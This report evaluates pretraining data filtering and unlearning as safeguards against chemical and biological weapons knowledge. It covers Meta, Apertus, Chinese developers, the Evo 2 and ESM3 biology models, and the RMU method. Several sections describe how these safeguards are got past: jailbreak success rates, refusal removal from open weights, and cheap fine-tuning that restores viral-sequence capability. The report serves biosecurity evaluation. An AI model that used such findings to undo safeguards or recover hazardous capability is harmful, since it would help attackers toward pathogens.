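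Meta did not test adversarial fine-tuning on Muse Spark or Muse Spark Contemplating because it assumed that attackers would not have the weights. This assumption is reasonable for a closed model, but it does not cover theft of the weights, when a filter would matter most.

Meta also has reasons to keep its filter narrow. It worked with more than 1,000 physicians on training data to improve Muse Spark's answers about health, and it may eventually offer researchers access to some of the dual-use abilities it now blocks. A broad filter on virology and toxicology would make both harder.

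### Apertus

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre lead the Apertus project, which develops language models as public infrastructure. The project released its first models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. For version 1.5, the team trained them further on text, images and audio (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*). Anyone can inspect the list of datasets and the code that prepared them.

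The Apertus project removes personal information and toxic text in many languages. It also excludes material with restrictive licences and pages whose owners have opted out of crawling, even if they opted out after the crawl. For images and audio, it otherwise relies on the dataset publishers' own filtering. The team does not mention a filter for weapons knowledge in its account of the training data. Lack of expertise is unlikely to be the reason, since Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, also co-wrote *DETER*, the study of how easily fine-tuning undoes filtering.

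The 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 scored 53.5% on WMDP as a whole and the larger model scored 56.7%, each up about two points from version 1.0. Llama 3.3 70B scored 57.1%. These scores combine biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so they cannot be compared with Muse Spark's 88.4% in biology alone. Xu and colleagues treated WMDP as a rough measure of dangerous knowledge but did not try to lower the score, because the test also partly measures general ability.

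Their main evidence on misuse comes from manual tests, whose results could have blocked the release. They expected users to remove the refusals from an open model, so they made versions without refusals and tested those alongside the normal ones. The testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian.

In the weapons test, the team assumed a moderately sophisticated attacker working at home. The versions without refusals produced realistic-looking instructions, but none of those the team examined were enough on their own to make a weapon at home, and none added anything to what is already on the web. In a separate test of military and other dual-use knowledge, neither these versions nor the normal models produced anything useful. The normal models refused less often in Serbian, but this did not change the decision to release them.

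The team left biological and nuclear weapons out of this assessment. It reasoned that a home attacker could not get the equipment or components, and that a medium-sized open model did not need the tests that a frontier model does. That reasoning doesn't cover an attacker who already works in a laboratory. Because of the exclusion, there is much less evidence on biology than on chemistry, and most of it is a WMDP score that the team didn't try to reduce.

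The project also gave early access to Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. Xu and colleagues do not report the laboratory's findings separately. They offer their own full review on request but keep the test criteria private because these could help attackers.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't show what it could learn from further training on weapons literature. The project's permissive licence and published training code make such training easier to attempt. Xu and colleagues say that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited capability, not its alignment. In a test of general harmful requests, the smaller model complied with 1.3% of direct requests but 31.5% of those that used human-written jailbreaks. Limited capability is a reasonable basis for releasing these models, but it will protect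 less as the project's models improve.

The measurements in this table all concern finished models, so none of them isolates the effect of a filter.

| Developer and model | Stated target | Method disclosed | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | Personal data, adult sites, unsafe or harmful sites | Filtering by website | Not isolated |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Not specified, but linked to refusals on biological and chemical weapons | None in the launch texts or the chemistry and biology chapter | Not isolated; 88.4% on WMDP biology and 49.7% on the VCT |
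| Google, Gemma 3 | Child-abuse material, personal and sensitive data, unsafe content | Automated filtering, described in general terms | Not isolated; Google rates CBRN knowledge as low |
| Apertus 1.5 | Personal data, toxic text, opted-out or restrictively licensed material | Code and dataset list published | No weapons filter named; 53.5% and 56.7% on WMDP |

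## What DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese developers filter and disclose

Chinese companies release many of the most capable open-weight models, including DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. A data filter would matter more for these models than for Meta's closed Muse Spark. Chinese rules require developers to check their training data for illegal content, and both DeepSeek and Alibaba, which develops Qwen, describe some screening for safety. But neither DeepSeek's statement on its training methods nor the Qwen3 report's account of data processing mentions CBRN weapons. Moonshot has filtered out one hazardous skill, hacking.

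### Rules written mostly for illegal content

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They require providers to use lawful sources of training data, respect intellectual property and personal information, and work to make the data accurate and diverse. They also prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is obscene, but they do not mention CBRN weapons. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do little to control how people abroad use downloaded weights.

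In February 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set numerical limits in its Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service:

- A provider should not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.
- People should check a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the training data, and at least 96% should pass.
- Keyword lists, classifiers or similar tools should check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that should pass.

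An item passes if it shows none of 31 listed risks. Eight of these are political or criminal, such as inciting subversion, harming the country's image or promoting terrorism. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable content in services that need to be accurate. None of the 31 mentions CBRN weapons. The list would presumably exclude a terrorist manual but not a paper on how a virus spreads. National standards that took effect in November 2025 built on this document, and one of them is specifically about pretraining and fine-tuning data.

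Adding weapons knowledge to the list would achieve little, because the limits suit common material and hazardous text is rare. If 1 document in 10,000 is hazardous, a random sample of 4,000 has a 67% chance of containing none. The provider could also find 160 bad documents in the sample and still pass. DeepSeek trained its largest V4 model on 33 trillion tokens. Two percent of that is 660 billion, more than O'Brien and colleagues used to train an entire model.

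The AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance rather than law, does cover weapons. The first version, from September 2024, recommends keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training data. The September 2025 revision lists loss of control over knowledge about these weapons as a separate risk. It notes that training data include the underlying science and that search tools can give a model more information. The framework doesn't define "sensitive data" precisely enough for a developer to build a filter from it, and it sets no pass rate.

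### DeepSeek

In its 2025 statement on how it trains its models, DeepSeek says it uses automatic filters to remove "hate speech, pornography, violence, spam, or potential infringement" from its raw data. It also tries to remove personal information, and combines algorithms with human review to reduce bias. These targets resemble those in the Chinese rules, and the South China Morning Post noted that the statement came while Beijing was tightening its oversight of the industry. A filter for violence might catch some text about weapons, but it would be unlikely to flag a laboratory protocol. The misuse concerns DeepSeek lists are privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination.

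DeepSeek gave a longer account of its safety work in the supplement to its Nature paper on the reasoning model R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The supplement describes a screening system that works after training. The system checks each user's question against a list of keywords. If one matches, it sends the conversation and 11 safety standards to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and may then retract the answer. One standard prohibits advice on making weapons, drugs or "controlled biochemicals". This is the supplement's clearest reference to chemical or biological hazards, and it applies to answers, not training data.

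To test R1, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, which gave 1,120 questions. The 28 kinds include drugs, violence, cults and threats to national security, but none is specific to CBRN weapons. GPT-4o graded the answers. The share it judged unsafe, in percent, was:

| | Plain questions | Questions with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 85.9 |
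| R1 with the screening system | 8.5 | 4.3 |

Someone who downloads R1 gets the model without the screening system. DeepSeek acknowledges this and advises companies that run the model to build a similar system, but an attacker would not build one. The system's success therefore shows little about the safety of the open weights.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a newer open-weight series, describes only one kind of filtering in its section on data. DeepSeek removed mass-produced and templated web pages because training on too much machine-made text can degrade a model. Its additions included more multilingual text, to capture rarer knowledge, and long documents, especially scientific papers and technical reports. DeepSeek says it largely kept the preprocessing it had used for V3. The report's table of contents lists no section on safety.

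The emphasis on scientific papers makes the model more likely to know hazardous biology, since those papers contain much of the specialised knowledge. DeepSeek could still have removed the most dangerous papers without saying so. The V4 report is mainly about making the model efficient with very long inputs, and a company might not mention a small safety filter there.

### Qwen and Kimi

Alibaba seems to have much of what it would need to filter out weapons-related text. According to the Qwen3 technical report, as quoted in the *Alibaba Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety. It used the labels to filter the data and choose the training mixture, and made these choices for individual pieces of text, not whole websites. If the labels are fine enough, Alibaba could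 remove only text that is both about virology and unsafe.

In the quoted passages, Alibaba doesn't explain what the safety label covers or what it did with text that scored badly. The label could cover pornography and political content, as the Chinese rules do. Stanford CRFM gave Alibaba no points for disclosing its data-processing methods, their purposes or how it carried them out. Alibaba also used a vision model to extract text from documents such as PDFs, which added trillions of tokens. Since most scientific papers circulate as PDFs, this step probably brought in a lot of technical biology and chemistry.

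Alibaba's rules for users are similarly general. Its *Model Governance* prohibits using Qwen to promote terrorism, exploit children, commit fraud or invade privacy, among other things, but has no separate entry for CBRN weapons. Alibaba has kept the weights of its top-tier Qwen models private since late 2025, and it has not disclosed the training data or methods of Qwen3.7-Max, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

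Moonshot's announcements focus on scale and efficiency. The summary of *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining data but not what the company removed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) credits part of K3's efficiency to refined "data recipes". According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot later released K3's weights and described how it collected the training data, but did not release the data. Outsiders therefore can't search it for hazardous papers.

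Moonshot has nevertheless gone further than the others by publishing a measured effect of filtering, a drop of about nine points in Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a cyberattack test. The company had a reason to start with hacking, because US and British agencies had found that K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits, as TechInformed reported. The K3.1 Pro result shows that a Chinese developer can and will filter a large model for a dangerous ability, though the test did not cover biology.

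### Tests of refusal and knowledge

Meta compared two Chinese models with its own in the safety report for Muse Spark. It used BioTIER, the questions SecureBio had marked for refusal in two of its tests, and a private set of prompts about chemical weapons. Meta reports these refusal rates, in percent:

| | BioTIER | Virology (VCT) | Human pathogens | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
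| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 96.6 |

The Chinese models refused far fewer of the BioTIER prompts. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini also answered more than 90% of the virology and pathogen questions that SecureBio thought a model should refuse. Kimi refused chemical-weapons prompts almost as often as GPT-5.4. The simplest explanation is that Moonshot trained Kimi to refuse requests that are plainly about chemical weapons, and did much less to make it refuse biology questions that a working scientist could ask.

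These rates don't show whether a developer filtered its data. Kimi K2.5 refused most of the chemical-weapons prompts but scored 82.0% on WMDP chemistry, slightly above GPT-5.4, so it evidently had a lot of the related knowledge. A heavily filtered model with no refusal training could have a refusal rate of zero, because BioTIER doesn't check whether answers are correct.

Knowledge scores are more informative. Kimi K2.5 scored 86.8% on WMDP biology and 41.6% on the VCT, nearly twice the human experts' average. The model retained a good deal of virology knowledge, whatever Moonshot may have removed. But its scores, like Muse Spark's, can't be used to measure a filter's effect without a matched unfiltered model.

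The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese models, mostly on subjects other than hazardous knowledge. Its first study of DeepSeek compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 tests of software engineering, cybersecurity, question answering, mathematics and safety, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on cybersecurity, software, scientific knowledge and mathematics. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro's science knowledge with olympiad questions and research problems. A model that knew nothing about weapons could still do well on all of these tests.

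For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI asked the model a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered them less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The test measured only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so it can't show whether Z.ai filtered hazardous knowledge out of the model.

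CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights, but tested the American models with their developers' screening systems switched on. Those systems may account for part of the gap, though the comparison still reflects what an attacker would face. CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on the potential for misuse, because people who have the weights can remove the model's refusals.

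The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models from several countries for biological and chemical risks in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The laboratory's framework, written with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, sets a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable risk. No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. These ratings don't isolate the effect of training data.

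### Whether one developer's filter matters

A developer might see little point in filtering its own model if other capable models are free to download. Filtering removes some useful science, and an attacker who finds that one model lacks the dangerous knowledge can switch to another. OpenAI made a similar argument for releasing gpt-oss, based on a comparison with Chinese models. The argument depends only on the other models being good enough at the dangerous tasks, whether or not they were filtered. Nobody has established that DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi are unfiltered.

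In Meta's restricted weapons tests, the strongest of three unnamed open-weight models did about as well as Muse Spark. The other two did much worse, and each reached the "possibly enabling" mark on only four biological tasks and no chemical ones. This is some evidence that few open-weight models are as capable as the strongest. If so, one or two leading developers could change what is available by filtering their models.

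The effect of one developer's filtering depends on whether other developers filter too. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the best open model today scores 50 on a scale of usefulness to an attacker. Two developers are about to release open models that would score 70 and 75 unfiltered, and filtering would bring either one down to 50.

| Who filters | Best score available to an attacker |
|---|---|
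| Neither | 75 |
| Only the developer of the weaker model | 75 |
| Only the developer of the stronger model | 70 |
| Both | 50 |

A developer that filters alone gains at most five points, but if both filter, they gain 25. Each can truthfully say that its own filter would achieve little, but if both skip filtering for that reason, the attacker gets the stronger model. No later filter can bring the score below 50, because nobody can recall the model that has already been released. Filtering is therefore more valuable for models that would set a new high score than for models that are catching up.

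The leading closed models are ahead of the free Chinese ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was roughly level with GPT-5.2 from the previous December. While that gap lasts, an attacker can't get the same general ability from a free model, so filtering a closed model could still limit the harm if the model is stolen or its other safeguards fail. But the lead may be smaller on the knowledge that a filter targets. On CAISI's olympiad-level science test, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0%, each with an error of about three points.

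The hardware needed to run the model is a weaker objection to the argument. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up about 800 gigabytes even at four bits each, so few individuals could run it at home. But an attacker could rent the hardware or use a company that hosts the model.

Rivals can change what they filter. Moonshot filtered hacking knowledge out of K3.1 Pro even though K3 was already free to download. If Moonshot and the other leading developers did the same for weapons biology, an American company could no longer assume that the next strong open model would supply whatever its own filter had removed.

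## Evo 2 and ESM3: viral data left out of biology models

Deciding which training data is hazardous is hard for developers of language models, but easier for developers of AI models that learn from DNA or proteins. DNA sequences are written with four letters, one for each kind of chemical base, and protein sequences with 20, one for each kind of amino acid. A model can learn to predict these letters much as a language model learns to predict words. Biologists then use it to judge whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, or to propose new sequences.

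The same abilities might help someone alter a dangerous virus. Developers often release the weights of these models, and filtering has become their usual safeguard. The best-known examples are Evo 2, a DNA model, and the open version of ESM3, a protein model. In both cases, the developers left out viral data and reported that their model became worse at handling viruses. Outside researchers then restored some of the lost ability with few resources, and a study from October 2026 measured the resources required.

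### A filter defined by biological labels

Sequence databases record which organism a sequence came from and, for many viruses, which hosts they infect. A developer can therefore filter by a rule, such as "no viruses that infect humans", without running a classifier on every entry. If the developer publishes the training data, anyone can search it for a virus that should be absent.

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues at the Arc Institute, Stanford University, Nvidia and elsewhere left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of Evo 2's training data, as they report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have nuclei, including animals, plants and fungi. The team wanted to avoid spreading the ability to "manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses", and consulted biosecurity experts who had raised concerns about the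 first Evo model. They trained the largest version of Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single base, and published the training data along with the weights.

EvolutionaryScale, the developer of ESM3, removed virus-related data from the open version's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords out of the part of the model that handles descriptions of protein function. According to *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), the stated aim was to make the model less capable on these sequences.

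Both developers define what they removed by category. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the October 2026 study by Aaron Maiwald, Roderick McNeill and colleagues, gives an idea of the amounts involved. In a standard protein database of about 50 million sequences, viral proteins made up 0.88% of entries, and proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes made up 0.26%.

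Biological labels still leave some difficult cases. Maiwald's team matched viruses to official lists of dangerous pathogens and had to add nine entries by hand. It also added three hantaviruses that cause human disease but had no human host on record. A larger problem is that filtering by label alone leaves in 1.9 million entries that were not labelled as viral but resembled viral proteins closely enough for the team to count them as relatives. That is more than four times the number of viral entries.

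The rule for Evo 2 also covers only one kind of pathogen. Brixi and colleagues kept data on bacteria and bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, in the training set. Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, 2026) found that Evo 2's internal activity can be used to predict whether a stretch of bacterial DNA confers antibiotic resistance and, less reliably, whether it makes the bacterium more harmful. They see this as a possible screening tool. The finding also confirms that the filter left knowledge of dangerous bacteria in the model.

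### The developers' own measurements

Brixi and colleagues checked the effect of their filter in three ways. They first measured perplexity, which is 4 for a model that gives the four bases equal probability and 1 for a model that always predicts the next base correctly and with certainty. Evo 2's perplexity was high on viruses that infect eukaryotes. Black and colleagues later measured a median of about 3.8 for the 7-billion-parameter version on human-infecting viruses, which is little better than guessing.

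The second check compared Evo 2's scores with laboratory experiments that had measured how well many mutants of a viral protein worked. The scores showed no correlation with the results. In the third, the team tried to get the model to generate proteins from human viruses, and the output was effectively random.

The developers of ESM3 found a similar pattern. According to Maiwald and colleagues, filtering substantially weakened the open model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins but did little damage to those about other proteins.

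All of these checks concern the models as released. Brixi and colleagues warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion, but did not report testing this themselves.

### Outside tests of Evo 2

In October 2025, researchers from Scale AI, Princeton University, SecureBio and other organisations published a set of tests called BioRiskEval. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Boyi Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used it to measure how well the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 predicted viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and how deadly different strains of influenza are in mice (virulence).

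Fine-tuning on viral sequences restored some of the missing ability. After less than one hour of training on close relatives of a virus, using a single H100 chip, the model predicted that virus about as well as harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in pretraining. Training on more distant relatives helped much less. In one family of viruses, perplexity fell by about 20% but stayed above the level for harmless DNA, and in another it did not fall significantly even after far more training.

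The researchers scored the model's predictions about mutations with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the mutants in the same order as the laboratory results and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Fine-tuning took about 29 hours on an H100 and raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. That was close to the score of ESM-2, an older protein model whose developers had not filtered out viral data.

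Evo 2 held some of this information before any fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a model's internal activity into a prediction, to the unmodified model. The probe reached a correlation of 0.159 on mutations, nearly as high as fine-tuning had achieved. On virulence it reached 0.46, by a different measure of correlation, and fine-tuning on influenza sequences raised that by only about 5%. The developers' second check had looked only at the model's output, where this information did not show.

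The probe results should be discounted somewhat, because the probe itself was trained on labelled examples. The researchers fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on DNA sequences. They report that Evo 2 scored 53% higher than Llama on mutations and 77% higher on virulence, which implies that Llama scored about 0.10 and 0.26. Much of the probe's performance therefore did not depend on Evo 2's training. The rest may come from what Evo 2 learned about genes and proteins in general from trillions of bases, rather than from knowledge of viruses in particular, since many of the same rules apply to viral proteins.

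A correlation of 0.16 is also weak. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a plain-language account of the tests by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, calls the model's predictions too modest and unreliable for easy misuse.

Black and colleagues ran a second test in November 2025, fine-tuning the same version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful human-infecting viruses. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on bacteriophages, which the original training data had included. The median perplexities were:

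| | Viruses used in fine-tuning | 12 viruses held back |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 before fine-tuning | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human-infecting viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The model became much better at predicting the viruses it had trained on and only slightly better at predicting the others. On the 12 viruses held back, its lead over the bacteriophage control was not statistically significant. Some of the improvement may be unrelated to viruses. The researchers had shortened the length of sequence the model could handle, and they suspect that this damaged the model and that any fine-tuning repaired some of the damage.

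The researchers also tested whether the model could recognise mutations that help SARS-CoV-2 escape the immune system, although no version had trained on that virus. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model fine-tuned on human-infecting viruses scored 0.59. The original and the control did no better than chance. A tool built for this task scored 0.80, so an attacker looking for such mutations would have little reason to fine-tune Evo 2 instead.

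This kind of attack now takes less skill. In Righetti, Lukosiute and Black's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to partly undo Evo 2's exclusion of viral data in a weekend, for about $760. The improvement on viruses held back from training was again not statistically significant, and Righetti, Lukosiute and Black think the risk of misuse is probably low because other public models already do better.

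### What a matched model adds

None of these tests could show how much of the lost ability came back, because nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2. The calculation would be:

share recovered = (filtered − fine-tuned) / (filtered − unfiltered)

In Black and colleagues' test, fine-tuning lowered perplexity on the held-back viruses from 3.83 to 3.55. It recovered 85% of the loss from filtering if an unfiltered Evo 2 would have scored 3.50, but 21% if it would have scored 2.50. ESM-2, the comparison that Wei and colleagues used, can't stand in for an unfiltered Evo 2 because it is a different kind of model, trained on proteins. It is also relatively poor at viral proteins even without a filter, so a model can match it without being especially good at them.

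Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and SecureBio, solved this problem by training all their models from scratch. They used the ESM-2 design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained every model for the same number of steps, on about 315 billion tokens, each an amino acid. The models were trained to predict hidden amino acids in a protein from the rest.

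The team trained an unfiltered model at each size and compared it with models trained under four filters. Each filter in this table removes everything that the ones below it remove:

| Filter | Entries removed | Share of database |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
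| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

At 3 billion parameters, it trained only the unfiltered model and those with the two broadest filters. That made 23 models in all.

The researchers tested each model on viral and non-viral proteins they had held back. They measured how well it predicted hidden amino acids, and compared its ranking of mutations with laboratory results from 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on others. They also tested whether its internal activity showed which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. They then fine-tuned filtered models on the viral proteins the filter had removed, until each matched the unfiltered model of the same size.

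### Larger losses in larger models

The table shows how much the two broadest filters weakened the models on viral proteins. Prediction error is in nats, and higher is worse. An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations.

| Parameters | Added error, viral proteins removed | Added error, relatives removed too | Change in mutation correlation, viral proteins removed | ExaFLOPs to undo the broadest filter |
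|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.007 | +0.001 | under 0.04 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.020 | −0.002 | under 0.04 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.086 | −0.019 | 0.29–0.44 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.161 | −0.068 | 4.1–4.6 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.259 | −0.124 | 14–24 |

(The last column concerns predicting hidden amino acids in bacteriophage and unclassified viral proteins, which took longer to recover than other groups.)

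The filter raised perplexity on viral proteins by about 30% (0.259 nats of added error) for the largest model and by less than 1% for the smallest. Error on non-viral proteins never changed by more than 0.008 nats.

The gap widens with model size because unfiltered models improve more on viral proteins as they grow. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and 0.071 for the filtered one. On other proteins, both gained about 0.23. Small models do poorly on viral proteins whatever data they train on, so filtering has little effect on them. Tests on the 8-million-parameter model alone would have missed most of the effect that filtering has on larger models.

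Removing the relatives also increased the error more in larger models, adding 0.012 nats at 150 million parameters and 0.086 at 3 billion. A likely reason is that larger models learn more about viral proteins from similar proteins elsewhere. At 650 million parameters, however, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but added only 1.6 times as much error.

These averages combine very different effects on different viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the added error in the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that predictions about mutations had become worse. The unfiltered model had performed best on retroviruses, so filtering could worsen its predictions most there. For influenza A, filtering out all viral proteins increased the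 error of the 650-million-parameter model by only 0.008 nats. The average loss on viral proteins is therefore a misleading measure of how the filter affected any particular pathogen.

Filtering would probably have a larger effect in fully trained models. The team trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when training stopped. But the team trained each model only once, so some of the differences between model sizes could be due to chance.

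### Under $80 to undo the filter

For the 3-billion-parameter model, full recovery took 12 to 20 hours on an H100, which the researchers estimate costs $47 to $79. The fine-tuning used at most 1.3 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the pretraining total. Recovering the ability to predict mutations took less compute, 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs. These figures are for an attacker who already has the removed sequences, a reasonable assumption for viral proteins because most of the relevant data is public.

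"Recovered" here means the average score matched the unfiltered model's, though scores in some individual laboratory tests remained lower. The fine-tuned models also became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, which would not matter to an attacker interested in viruses.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the compute needed for recovery could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, since it rose with every clear step up in size. Their largest step supports this only weakly. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token as the 650-million-parameter one. Dividing its 14 to 24 exaFLOPs by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9, a range that includes the smaller model's 4.1 to 4.6. The larger model may therefore have needed no more data, only more compute to process it. Pretraining gets more expensive with size for the same reason, so anyone who can afford to train a large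 model can easily afford to repair one. The rising cost would matter more to an attacker who only downloads the weights, but it starts at just $79.

An attacker can restore some of the lost performance on viruses without using any viral sequences. Fine-tuning the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory results for mutations in non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral mutations. It closed only 33% on a separate set of viral experiments less closely related to the training data. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered one stayed behind.

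When the team filtered out only some viral families, performance fell mostly on those families, so the models had not learned much about one family from others. This is encouraging for efforts to control access to data. A filter cannot keep public sequences away from an attacker, but restricting access to new and especially dangerous data might keep attackers from getting it. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would treat some biological data much like sensitive health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

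### Lessons for language models

The warning about averages applies equally to language models, because a single score can hide very different effects on different hazards. The effect grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford also found when they filtered medical text, although neither experiment tested models larger than 3 billion parameters.

Recovery after fine-tuning is harder to compare. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered language model on 305 million tokens and it still lagged behind the unfiltered one, whereas the protein models recovered fully. But the 3-billion-parameter protein model needed more than twice as many tokens, so some of the apparent difference in durability may come from how long each team kept training. The token counts also can't be used to determine which filter was more durable, because a token of text and a single amino acid don't carry the same amount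 of information.

An attacker can look up the missing viral sequences by name in a public database, already labelled and in the format the model uses. Good training text on weapons is harder to find and recognise. The same labels let developers of biology models filter precisely. Removing nearly 5% of a protein database left performance on other proteins almost unchanged, because most proteins have little to do with viruses. Language-model developers can't filter as precisely, because no database label separates dangerous virology from useful virology in prose.

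The ESM-2 models can't look up related proteins at inference time, whereas language models can use a hazardous document in the prompt. Some newer protein models can look up related proteins, and Maiwald and colleagues warn that filtering may be less effective for them.

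## Unlearning and removable modules: why they have rarely shipped

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, but unlearning can be applied to a finished model. It can take as few as 500 training steps, and it has lowered scores on multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology more than filtering has. But unlearning also makes the model worse at neighbouring subjects, and the removed knowledge usually returns after a little more training. Two newer methods, Selective Gradient Masking and GRAM, collect hazardous knowledge in one part of the model during pretraining so that the developer can delete that part later. In small experiments, they have worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic staff worked on both, but the company says it has not applied GRAM to any production model.

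### How RMU works

The best-known unlearning method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with WMDP in 2024. An early draft called it CUT, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) treats the two names as equivalent. RMU changes a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model reads text. It pushes the activations at one layer towards a fixed random direction when the text is hazardous, and otherwise keeps them close to the original model's.

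Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write this as a loss with two parts, which training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

forget loss = average over hazardous texts of ‖h(x) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over ordinary texts of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

The symbols mean:

- x is a text.
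- h(x) is the activation at the chosen layer of the model being changed, averaged over the tokens of x.
- h₀(x) is the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model.
- u is a random direction of length 1, drawn once and then fixed.
- c is a number that sets how far along u the activations should go.
- α sets how much weight the retain loss has.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two activations.

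Dang and colleagues used the seventh layer and set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200. They changed the weights of only three layers, in 500 steps of four texts each. The hazardous texts came from the collections released with WMDP, and the ordinary texts came from Wikipedia.

After this training, the layers above the seventh receive almost the same meaningless signal whatever the hazardous text says. The model becomes less confident about the next token and gives wrong or nonsensical answers. CUT had used a calculated direction, the difference between the model's activations when told that it was a novice and when told that it was an expert. A random direction turned out to work about as well. The scores, in percent, were:

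| | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, original, Dang and colleagues | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU, Dang and colleagues | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |

Both models that Li and colleagues treated with unlearning had a retained score of about 0.11 in biology. Anthropic's filter left a retained score of 0.67 on WMDP, and the *Deep Ignorance* filters left 0.50 to 0.58 on that paper's multiple-choice biology questions. The comparison is rough because the models and question sets differ, but unlearning looks much more effective than filtering when models are tested as released.

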